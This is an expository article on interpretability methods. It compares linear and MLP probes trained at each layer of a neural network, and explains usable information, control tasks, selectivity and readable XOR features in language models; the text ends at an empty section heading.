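# Comparing linear and MLP probes across layers to find where a neural network computes a quantity

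## What the two probes are and what question they answer

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations (internal values) of a larger neural network, which stays unchanged during the training. If a probe can predict from the activations in layer 10 of a language model whether a verb is in the past tense, then those activations carry information about tense. To find where a network computes a quantity, researchers often train a linear probe and a somewhat more powerful MLP probe at every layer and compare how the accuracy of each changes with depth.

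### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. These lists are the network's activations. They depend on the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length, and from then on keeps one such vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer of the transformer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP block works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one adds its output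 to it:

vector after layer k = vector before layer k + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a block adds stays there unless a later block removes it. So a probe at layer 20 has access to anything layer 5 added that later blocks haven't removed.

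Each block adds its output to the stream, but that output depends nonlinearly on the incoming vector. The vector at one layer is therefore not a linear function of the vectors at the layer before, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses. Comparing layers is interesting because a quantity that is not a weighted sum of the numbers at layer 11 can be one at layer 12.

### The two formulas

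Write x for the activation vector at one layer and one token position. The target quantity is whatever the probe has to predict from x: a part of speech, a square on a game board, the answer to a sum. When the target has several classes, a linear probe computes

softmax(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class. Multiplying a row by x gives a weighted sum of the activations, b adds a constant, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. When the target is a number, the probe has no softmax and computes a single weighted sum plus a constant, so it is an ordinary linear regression.

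MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network. An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))

W₁ produces a set of weighted sums, the hidden units. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ takes weighted sums of the results. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the formulas for both probes and omit the constant terms from the MLP version for brevity, but in practice each weighted sum includes one. The transformer's own MLP blocks do similar arithmetic, but the probe is separate from the model and its results are not fed back into it.

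Only the ReLU step makes the MLP probe more expressive than the linear probe. Suppose the activations contain two features, p and q, each either 0 or 1, and the target is whether exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe fails because no cut-off on a weighted sum of p and q separates the two cases. An MLP probe can compute this new feature from p and q with two hidden units, since ReLU(p + q) − 2 ReLU(p + q − 1) equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

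An MLP probe also has many more weights to fit than a linear probe. With 4,000 activations as input and two classes, a linear probe has about 8,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 64 hidden units has about 256,000.

### Where the two probes came from

Researchers used probes slightly before the method had that name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network to find out what syntax it had learned without having syntax built in.

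Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put linear classifiers at many depths of the same network and called them probes. They compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Their networks classified images, and each probe had to predict the same classes as the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

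Several people suggested multi-layer probes to the researchers using linear ones, who thought the idea "premature" and named one drawback, the loss of convexity. Training this kind of linear classifier is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false minimum. An MLP probe has no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same data can reach different solutions.

Other researchers used MLP probes anyway, because a useful property might be encoded nonlinearly in the activations, and a linear probe would then miss it. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, designed ten probing tasks for sentence vectors and gave each one 100,000 training sentences, partly so that large multi-layer classifiers would have enough data if the property was encoded nonlinearly. By 2019 Hewitt and Liang judged MLP probes at least as popular as linear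 ones. The field has never settled on one of the two, and Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, give this as their reason for reporting both.

### A layer sweep, step by step

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe separately at every layer and plots accuracy against depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran sweeps with both linear and MLP probes on 25 language models, and their procedure is typical.

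1. Choose the target quantity and label the data. One of their targets was a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. A probe for inflection has to put *walked* with *jumped*, whereas a probe for the underlying word has to put *walked* with *walk*.

2. Run the model on the labelled inputs and record the activations. This means choosing a token position as well as a layer. Li and Subramani took the residual stream at the target word, and at its last piece where the tokenizer had split the word. Saving the activations to disk pays off, because every probe passes over them many times: Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50 but read 6,000 a second from the drive.

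3. Split the data into a part for training and a part for testing. The split should keep near-copies of an example on one side. Dimofte and colleagues, who probed language models steering an agent through a grid maze, split by whole chains of reasoning, so that no chain contributed tokens to both parts. Conneau and colleagues made sure in their tense task that no verb form in the test set had occurred in training.

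4. Train one linear probe and one MLP probe per layer, leaving the model's weights alone. A 32-layer model needs 64 probes for one target at one position. Li and Subramani used an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. Their linear probe was a classifier with one weight vector per class, which they fitted by regression onto the labels, so that a closed formula gave the weights directly.

5. Test every probe on the held-out part and plot the two curves.

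If a linear probe predicts the target on held-out data, the target is linearly decodable at that layer. The probe gap is the MLP probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's accuracy at the same layer. In the maze study, the best layer of GPT-OSS-20B for predicting the agent's next move was layer 17. At the token positions the researchers had selected, the linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.818 at that layer and the MLP probe reached 0.873, a probe gap of about 0.055. Guessing among the four moves would give 0.25. To summarize where a probe's accuracy rises in one number, researchers can set a threshold in advance and report the onset layer, which is the first layer at which the probe passes the threshold.

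### What the two curves are supposed to reveal

Suppose a network takes an image of a multiplication, such as 7 × 8, and outputs an image of the answer. It has to recognise the digits, multiply them and draw the result. Say it has recognised the digits by layer 4 and has the product at layer 8. The target quantity is the product, and the linear probe is a linear regression that predicts it.

At layer 4 the linear probe does badly because it can only compute a weighted sum of the digits, and their product is not a weighted sum. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the best weighted sum predicts about 47 for 7 × 8, and it rounds to the right product for only 4 of the 100 possible pairs. At layer 8 the network's activations represent the product directly, so the linear probe can recover it.

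The MLP probe can predict the product before the network computes it. The product of a and b equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and a few dozen hidden units can reproduce both squares exactly at whole numbers, so the probe can multiply the two digits itself using what is available at layer 4. With enough hidden units and training examples, it may even predict the product from the raw pixels with some success, because the pixels already determine the product and later layers cannot add information about it that the image lacked (the data processing inequality).

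So the MLP curve rises early, when the factors are present, and the linear curve rises late, when the network has combined them. On this reasoning, the network computes the product at the layer where the linear probe catches up, and a large gap between the probes followed by a small one would be a sign of that computation.

The example depends on the operation. If the picture had shown 7 + 8, the linear probe for the answer would have succeeded at layer 4, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum and can therefore add the two numbers itself. The linear probe's curve would then have risen before the network had added anything.

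Researchers also infer where a model computes a quantity from linear probe accuracy alone. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains a separate linear classifier at each layer of a language model for quantities such as carries and the digits of the result. It treats accuracy at or near 100% on held-out problems as a sign that the model has formed a stable representation of the quantity at that layer, and uses this to identify the critical layers. The choice of target matters as much as the choice of probe. Researchers looking for the board inside Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game, at first succeeded only with MLP probes, but linear probes worked once someone described the squares differently.

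### Four claims inside "the model computes it at layer k"

The statement "the model computes the product at layer 8" contains four claims, and each can be true at a layer where some of the others are false.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that something about the product could in principle be worked out from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines information as present when some decoder using the activations does better than a specified predictor without them. In the calculator, this is true from the first layer on, before any arithmetic.

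Linear decodability is a stricter condition. A weighted sum of the activations must recover the product on inputs the probe has not seen. Decodability depends on both the activations and the class of decoders, so a claim about it means little unless it names the class. In the calculator, the product is linearly decodable at layer 8 but not at layer 4. It may well be linearly decodable at layers 9 to 12 too, since the residual stream keeps what blocks have written to it.

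Because of that persistence, being able to read the product at layer 8 doesn't show that layer 8 produced it. Layer 8 produced the product if one of its blocks took in activations from which the product was not yet readable in this form and added an output that made it readable. A probe on the residual stream reads the accumulated total, so it can't show which block contributed what. In a transformer, the model may also have computed the quantity several layers earlier at a different token position, and an attention block in layer 8 may only have copied it to the position the researcher probed.

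The last property is use, also called causal use, which means that the model's output depends on the information, so changing the information inside the model would change the output. The calculator could write the product at layer 8 and then compute its answer without reading that product. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this possibility in general terms, saying that an internal state can hold relevant information in a decodable format and still be "causally inert" in the system. According to Belinkov, early probing work largely assumed that the model uses what the probe finds. More recent writing distinguishes what a probe can find from what the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that finding a variable in the activations does not establish whether or where the information enters the computation. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on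 probing, gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy from a model that probably has no use for vowel counts. Dimofte and colleagues treat the accuracy of their maze probes as a measure of decodability only, and do not claim that the model acts on the direction the probes read out.

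## What theory says about information and readability

### A later layer cannot hold more information

The data processing inequality, which came up in the calculator example, is a theorem of Shannon's information theory. It implies that if probes measured information in Shannon's sense, a probe that sees a whole layer could never do better at a later layer than at an earlier one.

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information between some activations X and a target Y is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from seeing X:

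I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the target, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who has seen X. Now let Xₖ stand for all the activations at layer k. The network computes Xₖ₊₁ from Xₖ and nothing else, and in that case

I(Xₖ₊₁; Y) ≤ I(Xₖ; Y)

The proof idea is that any good decoder for layer k+1 can be turned into an equally good one for layer k. The new decoder runs the model's next layer on Xₖ, then applies the original decoder to the result.

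Alain and Bengio had this in mind when they introduced their probes. A picture of the savannah holds at most one bit of information about whether it shows a lion, and no layer can add to that. Yet their linear probes improved with depth, which they admit looks like a contradiction at first. They explain it by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, which is a file's raw bytes printed as digits. The dump contains more information, but a person who needs to know whether there is a lion can use only the photograph.

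Layers usually don't lose information either. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this for BERT, an early transformer language model, assuming that no two different contexts ever produce exactly the same vector. This assumption is mild if one ignores rounding. It implies that BERT's vectors determine the sentence, so they hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The same argument works at any layer that meets the assumption. If every layer does, the true mutual information between a layer's whole set of activations and the sentence's grammar would be the same at every depth.

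### One token position can still gain

Most probes see one token position, and the inequality doesn't hold for a single position, because attention brings in material from the others.

Pimentel and colleagues give the example of the word *love*, which is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". Before the first attention block, the vector at *love* encodes only the word and its position in the sequence, so a probe of any size can only guess the word's grammatical role from those two facts. After attention adds information about the neighbouring words, the vector at the same position can be enough to determine the role. The full set of vectors already contained that information before attention.

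Probe performance at a single position can therefore rise from one layer to the next because attention brought in new information, or because a layer rearranged information the position already had. A large MLP probe helps to distinguish these cases, but not conclusively. If it fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 6, either new information arrived or layer 6 put existing information into a form that the probe can decode. Training the probe on all positions together rules out the arrival of new information, but makes the input far larger.

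If later layers receive no new information about the target, probe performance can rise across layers only because the target has become easier for that kind of probe to read.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn readability into a quantity. They begin with a set V of allowed predictors, which they call the predictive family. V might contain every linear probe with a softmax, or every MLP probe with 64 hidden units. Each predictor f takes the activations x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The entropies in Shannon's formula then give way to the losses of the best predictor in the family:

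H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same for predictors that receive no activations

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 1 loses 0 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit. Usable information is how many fewer bits per example the best predictor in V loses when it can use the activations. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring the input.

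Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains all possible functions. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian spread, it equals the target's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. The R² of a linear probe for a numeric quantity is therefore a measure of usable information, up to a scale factor.

Usable information can grow with depth because the proof of the inequality no longer holds. That proof turned a decoder for layer k+1 into a decoder for layer k by running the next layer first. Running the next layer and then taking a weighted sum is not the same as taking a weighted sum of layer k, so no linear probe can do this. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. An opponent with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted text is just as informative in Shannon's sense.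 But its usable information is close to zero for any realistic language-processing program, and decrypting it creates usable information.

The definition also implies that the probe gap, measured in bits and with perfect training, is never negative. This is because an MLP probe with enough hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every number z. A negative gap in real data means that the MLP probe overfitted or trained badly. Linear families have the practical advantage here. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

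### A worked example with two bits

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information about a target but low usable information for linear predictors if it encodes the target in a highly nonlinear form. The smallest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), the target from the previous section that is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1.

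Let a and b be two fair, independent bits, and let the activations at some layer be just the pair (a, b). The activations determine a XOR b, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, gains nothing from a and b. The target is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true of b. Any weight on a that helps in the case (1, 0) hurts equally in the case (1, 1). The lowest loss comes from setting both weights to zero and predicting 50% every time. That loss is 1 bit per example, the same as for a predictor without activations, so the usable information is 0 bits.

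The two-unit ReLU probe described earlier produces a score equal to the XOR. Scaling this score up brings the probe's probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so the probe gains the full bit.

Now suppose the next layer adds one more activation, c = ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | a XOR b | c | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

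The last column is a weighted sum of the activations and matches the target, so the linear probe now succeeds as well.

| Activations | Shannon information | Linear probe gains | MLP probe gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b, c) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the linear probe's curve shows which layer computes the quantity. The MLP probe's curve is flat because the probe can compute the quantity itself from the activations before that layer.

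On an XOR target, a linear classifier can reach 75% accuracy even though logistic regression gains 0 bits from the same activations. The cut-off a + b > 0.5 gets three of the four cases right, and no linear cut-off does better. The accuracy to beat is therefore 75% rather than 50%. A logistic regression fitted to a large but finite sample has tiny weights whose signs depend on chance. It is right in the cases that the sample over-represents, so its accuracy on fresh data is 25%, 50% or 75%.

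The new activation c is a AND b, not the XOR. The linear probe computes the XOR with its own weighted sum of a, b and c, and the model itself may use only the AND.

### Harder targets

An MLP probe can easily decode a target that depends on only two bits. With a harder target, its curve should also rise at some layer, and the definitions suggest which one. This paragraph and the next rely on reasoning, not experimental results. Take eight fair bits and let the target be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose one layer computes the parity of each of four pairs, the next combines these into two values, and a third produces the answer. A linear probe gains nothing until the third layer, because before that the answer still requires an XOR.

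An MLP probe needs only eight hidden units to express the parity of eight bits, but learning it is harder. Training has to pick out those eight bits among thousands of other activations, from a limited number of examples, and fit a function that changes whenever any one of them flips. The probe may well fail at the input, succeed after one layer, when four values remain to combine, and succeed easily after two. Its curve would then rise a layer or two before the linear probe's. The rise marks the depth at which a probe of that size can learn the remaining computation from the available training data, so ten times the data could produce an earlier rise in the same model.

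For some targets, it is the linear curve that misleads instead. A linear classifier can predict a AND b perfectly from the raw bits, using the cut-off a + b > 1.5, before any layer has computed it. Linear regression can't fit the AND exactly, and its best fit misses by 0.25 in each of the four cases. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction between boolean features that are linearly represented up to a small error and those that are only "ReLU-linearly" represented. On the raw bits, the AND is in the second group because it equals ReLU(a + b − 1). Regression is therefore a better choice than classification for finding where a network computes an AND.

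### Should one always use the best probe?

Pimentel and colleagues think the habit of preferring simple probes is a mistake. They hold that probing is naturally an attempt to estimate mutual information, and the mathematics then gives a clear instruction. For a target T and a representation R,

I(R; T) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss in bits)

The gap between the two sides is exactly how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Every probe underestimates the information, and a better probe underestimates it by less, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself without finding anything in the representation, and they proposed control tasks with random labels to detect this. Pimentel and colleagues answer that, in terms of information, learning the task and finding the structure are the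 same thing.

They followed their own advice with multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes at a time with random settings and keeping the best. They did the same with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, the probes extracted more information from BERT's vectors than from fastText's in only five of the eleven languages. In English the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information as fastText's, since BERT's vector determines the word and hence the word's fastText vector. But in the other six languages the probes extracted slightly less from BERT's vectors, so even the best of 50 had failed to extract everything.

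Pimentel and colleagues accept that their argument undermines probing itself. If BERT's vectors hold exactly the information in the sentence, a perfect probe teaches us about language but nothing about BERT. They call the search for syntax in the vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition. They recommend that future work define how easy the information is to extract, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

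Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw a different conclusion from the same theorem: estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A code that gives every sentence its own whole number would have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors do, and nobody would call it equally useful. An encrypted document likewise has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. What matters is the work that the network has done to make a property accessible, and usable information measures that work. On their view, choosing a family V amounts to a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes the property. (Their paper goes on to build a method for discounting what a simpler baseline already explains.)

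Hewitt and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to locate a computation. A quantity that stays constant across layers can't show which layer does the computing, and the better an MLP probe approximates mutual information, the less its results vary across layers. Strong probes are still useful for testing claims that information is absent. If someone claims that a token position at layer 3 carries no information about tense, a linear probe performing at chance is weak evidence, and the same result from the best MLP probe anyone can train is much stronger evidence.

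That leaves the question of why V should be linear and not some other restricted family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call the restriction arbitrary. A partial justification is that a transformer's attention and MLP blocks begin, after a rescaling step, by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next block can use a linearly decodable quantity immediately. But the blocks then apply nonlinear steps, and may make good use of a quantity that no linear probe can read.

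### Information for a learner with limited data

Usable information assumes that the best predictor in the family is available, but a real probe has to find it from examples. Pimentel and Cotterell account for this by defining information for a Bayesian agent, a predictor that starts with a prior belief over its own weights and updates it on N labelled examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is the agent's average loss on the target without the representation minus its average loss with it, both measured after the N examples.

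The data processing inequality fails for this quantity too, so processing can increase it. More surprisingly, extra information can make an agent's predictions worse. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins, but the agent initially gives a match a probability of 2/3. Seeing Y then makes its predictions of X worse by about 0.085 bits per toss. Similarly, when Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label grammatical relations from very few examples, the high-dimensional vectors of BERT and its relatives did worse than no representation at all, because the probes overfitted. The smaller fastText vectors helped from early on.

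With unlimited data, the Bayesian quantity approaches Shannon's mutual information if the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution, and usable information if they don't. On this account, the interesting question is how fast it rises as data is added. Pimentel and Cotterell plotted it for training sets ranging from one example to an entire annotated corpus. Random word vectors started far behind fastText vectors and slowly approached them, as the theory predicts when both kinds of vector identify the word.

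In a layer sweep, the MLP probe's performance curve depends on the size of its training set. An MLP probe that fails at layer 4 with 2,000 examples may succeed there with 200,000, which changes the gap between the linear and MLP probes at that layer even though the model is the same.

### Language models with readable XORs

The linear probe looked more reliable than the MLP probe in the two-bit example, where its curve rose exactly at the layer that did the necessary computation. In real models, the curve can also rise for combinations that the model has no evident reason to compute.

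Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, discusses Marks's 2024 observation that linear probes can often read the XOR of two features from a language model. One test used LLaMA-2-13B and short statements about cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained the word *not*. At layer 14, on the final full stop, linear probes predicted the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" almost perfectly on held-out statements, though this XOR has no obvious use to the model. Other pairs of unrelated features gave similar results, such as whether a text's second-to-last word was *true* or *false* and whether its last word was *banana* or *shed*.

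The effect doesn't always appear. A test on another model combined the Alice and Bob prefixes with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes scored above 90% on each feature but no higher than 75% on their XOR, which a linear cut-off can reach from the two features alone. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the XOR probe passed 75% only at the last layer of an early checkpoint, after 16,000 training steps.

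Even a slight interaction between features a and b can make their XOR linearly readable. If each feature adds its own fixed vector regardless of the other, the average activation vectors for the four combinations of a and b form a parallelogram. The two cases where XOR is true lie at opposite corners, and because the diagonals cross, no linear classifier can separate them from the other two. But if the presence of b changes the contribution of a even slightly, in a direction outside the parallelogram's plane, the four points become the corners of a flattened tetrahedron. A linear classifier can separate any set of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest, so every boolean function of a and b becomes linearly readable. The displacement only has to be large compared with the scatter of the activations in that direction.

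People disagree about what causes the displacement. One proposal is interference, in which features a and b rely on some of the same attention heads and neurons, so a head that is processing b contributes a little less to a. Another is that the model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with "a and b together", and the probe combines them. A third is that the model computes such combinations directly because they are useful. An XOR with *not*, for example, would be useful because *not* flips the truth of a statement, and early layers might compute many combinations before it is clear which ones will be needed for the rest of the text.

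Newgas's own explanation comes from a toy model, a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons with 100 binary inputs, of which three are active at a time. He trained it to make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, which is 4,950 ANDs from 1,000 neurons. In the solution it found, each neuron connects to every input with one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs the neurons then fall into four classes:

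- A, with the positive weight on both inputs
- B1, with the positive weight on the first input only
- B2, with the positive weight on the second input only
- C, with the negative weight on both

Ignoring noise from the other inputs, the AND equals 4(A + C − B1 − B2), where each letter stands for the typical output of that class. The four classes respond differently enough that other weighted sums give any other function of the two inputs. For example, the XOR is (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C. The network was not trained to provide the XOR, which is a by-product of computing ANDs, as in the two-bit example, but here for thousands of pairs at once. With many more than three active inputs, the noise grows and cruder solutions replace this one.

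Readable XORs should make linear probes less reliable on unfamiliar data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a using only examples in which b is 0. On those examples a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe could learn either one, but they are opposite when b is 1. In practice linear probes often transfer rather well. In the LLaMA experiment, a probe for the truth of a statement, trained only on Alice's statements, also worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. Newgas suggests that the size of the weights explains why probes transfer. In his toy model the largest weight for reading the XOR is 40/3, against 4 for reading a single input, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the single input. The LLaMA activations are consistent with this explanation, since the two basic features were visible along the first and third directions of greatest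 variation, and their XOR only from about the sixth onwards.

### What random networks make readable

The evidence is mixed on the simplest explanation for readable XORs, which is that any large collection of nonlinear functions will contain them by chance. After the weights within each of LLaMA's weight matrices were shuffled, linear probes could still detect Alice and *not*, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, so the XOR in that model depended on something training had produced. In a separate test that sent vectors of plus and minus ones through ten random ReLU blocks, the XOR of two entries became readable only when the input contained many copies of each. Transformers store features in a way that is closer to many copies than to a single entry. Newgas also found that a frozen random first layer still gave a similar pattern of readout, with somewhat more error.

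Random layers can help a linear probe read easier targets. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. This makes sense because a linear probe on a random ReLU layer has the same form as an MLP probe on the layer before, except that its first set of weights is untrained. If the random layer is wide enough, the probe can find a useful combination of its outputs.

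Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generalize this point in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They use the theory of random features to show that any sufficiently smooth target becomes linearly decodable, to any desired precision, once a random feature map has enough outputs. The number needed is an empirical question, and it was small in their simulation. They drew two numbers at random, turned them into 256 random cosine features, and passed these through a ReLU network with random weights. At network widths of about 100 or more, a linear regression recovered the two numbers with an R² close to 1, as good as in a network trained for the purpose.

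To separate the trained network from the random one, they reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, the numbers explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in the random network. The random network also carries the two numbers, but most of the variance in its activations comes from curvature that the probe ignores. Kutluozen and colleagues also test whether the directions of greatest variation are linear functions of the target, and whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random map, but the probed factors were far from dominating their representations.

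The backward test suits a simulation with two underlying numbers better than it suits a language model. A low score shows only that the target doesn't dominate the activations, and dominating them is a much stronger property than being linearly decodable. A language model represents many things at once, so part of speech or a carried digit will account for a small share of the variance even if the model computes it and relies on it. The transfer test is less demanding, and a wide enough random network can pass it. In the simulation, random networks matched the trained ones on unfamiliar data at large widths.

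## Controls that separate the probe's work from the model's

A probe can score well on a layer that contains little information about the target beyond what is in the raw input. A part-of-speech probe, for example, can learn from its training data that *the* is a determiner and *dog* is a noun, so it needs only the word's identity from the activations. Researchers have developed several controls to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from shortcuts like this.

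### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task in 2019, which keeps the inputs and replaces the labels with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, choosing common tags more often. If *dog* is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. A language model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

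Each word keeps the same tag throughout the control task, so a probe can apply the tags it memorises in training to held-out sentences. A probe that memorises perfectly labels every word from the training data correctly and has to guess the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two recurrent layers above it. These are the results for the first recurrent layer, in percent:

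| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points more accurate on the random one. Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain MLP probes, but it did not improve selectivity here. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also improved selectivity.

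The MLP probe's extra accuracy was less easy to dismiss on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP probe reached 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function can't extract. But the MLP probe was even more accurate on the control task than on the real one, at 93.0%.

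The probes' mistakes are more direct evidence of what they did on the real task than selectivity, which measures what a probe could do from memory. The MLP probe often tagged *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a plural marker and a proper noun separately and combined the two. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

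Control tasks aren't designed to detect when a probe combines features. In the calculator example, a control task would assign a random number to each pair of digits. A small MLP probe at layer 4 could learn to multiply the digits but fail to memorise the random numbers. Its selectivity would then be high even though the model had not yet multiplied the digits. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that the probe isn't a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether the probe or the model did the multiplication.

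### Two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. Selectivity, however, was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first), because accuracy on random tags fell by six points between the layers while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.6.

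Their explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. They also probed an untrained recurrent layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. That probe reached 96.3% accuracy, so on accuracy alone ELMo's second layer looks hardly better than random weights. But the untrained layer's selectivity was only 20.6, which suggests that its probe relied much more on recognising words.

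"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" leaves open which of ELMo's layers represents parts of speech better, and I don't think selectivity can settle it. Selectivity subtracts the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one, so it penalises a layer for keeping word identity readable, even if that layer also represents parts of speech well.

### Selectivity in newer models

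Li and Subramani added control tasks to their sweeps of 25 language models. For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. For the lexeme, or underlying word, the accuracy of linear probes on English started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Lexeme selectivity stayed close to zero throughout. They conclude that surface correlations account for most of the high accuracy in early layers.

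A simpler explanation is that the real task and the control task are nearly the same here. A probe that maps *walked* to *walk* has to learn a separate label for almost every word family, and in the control task it has to learn a label for every word form. A probe that does well on one should do well on the other, whatever the model represents. Li and Subramani caution that lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection and that rare words cause many of the errors.

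They also subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP probe's to get a "linear separability gap." The probe gap, by contrast, compares only accuracies on the real task. The separability gap was negative for lexemes at all depths, even though the MLP probes were more accurate. For inflection it was negative on average, though it varied a lot. They think an MLP probe's extra capacity tends to pick up spurious correlations.

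For inflection, at least, a ceiling on accuracy could produce much of this result. If a linear probe already scores above 0.9, an MLP probe can gain only a few points on the real task but many on the random one. A negative gap then shows that the MLP probe is better at memorising, not that whatever else it found was spurious.

### What the control score depends on

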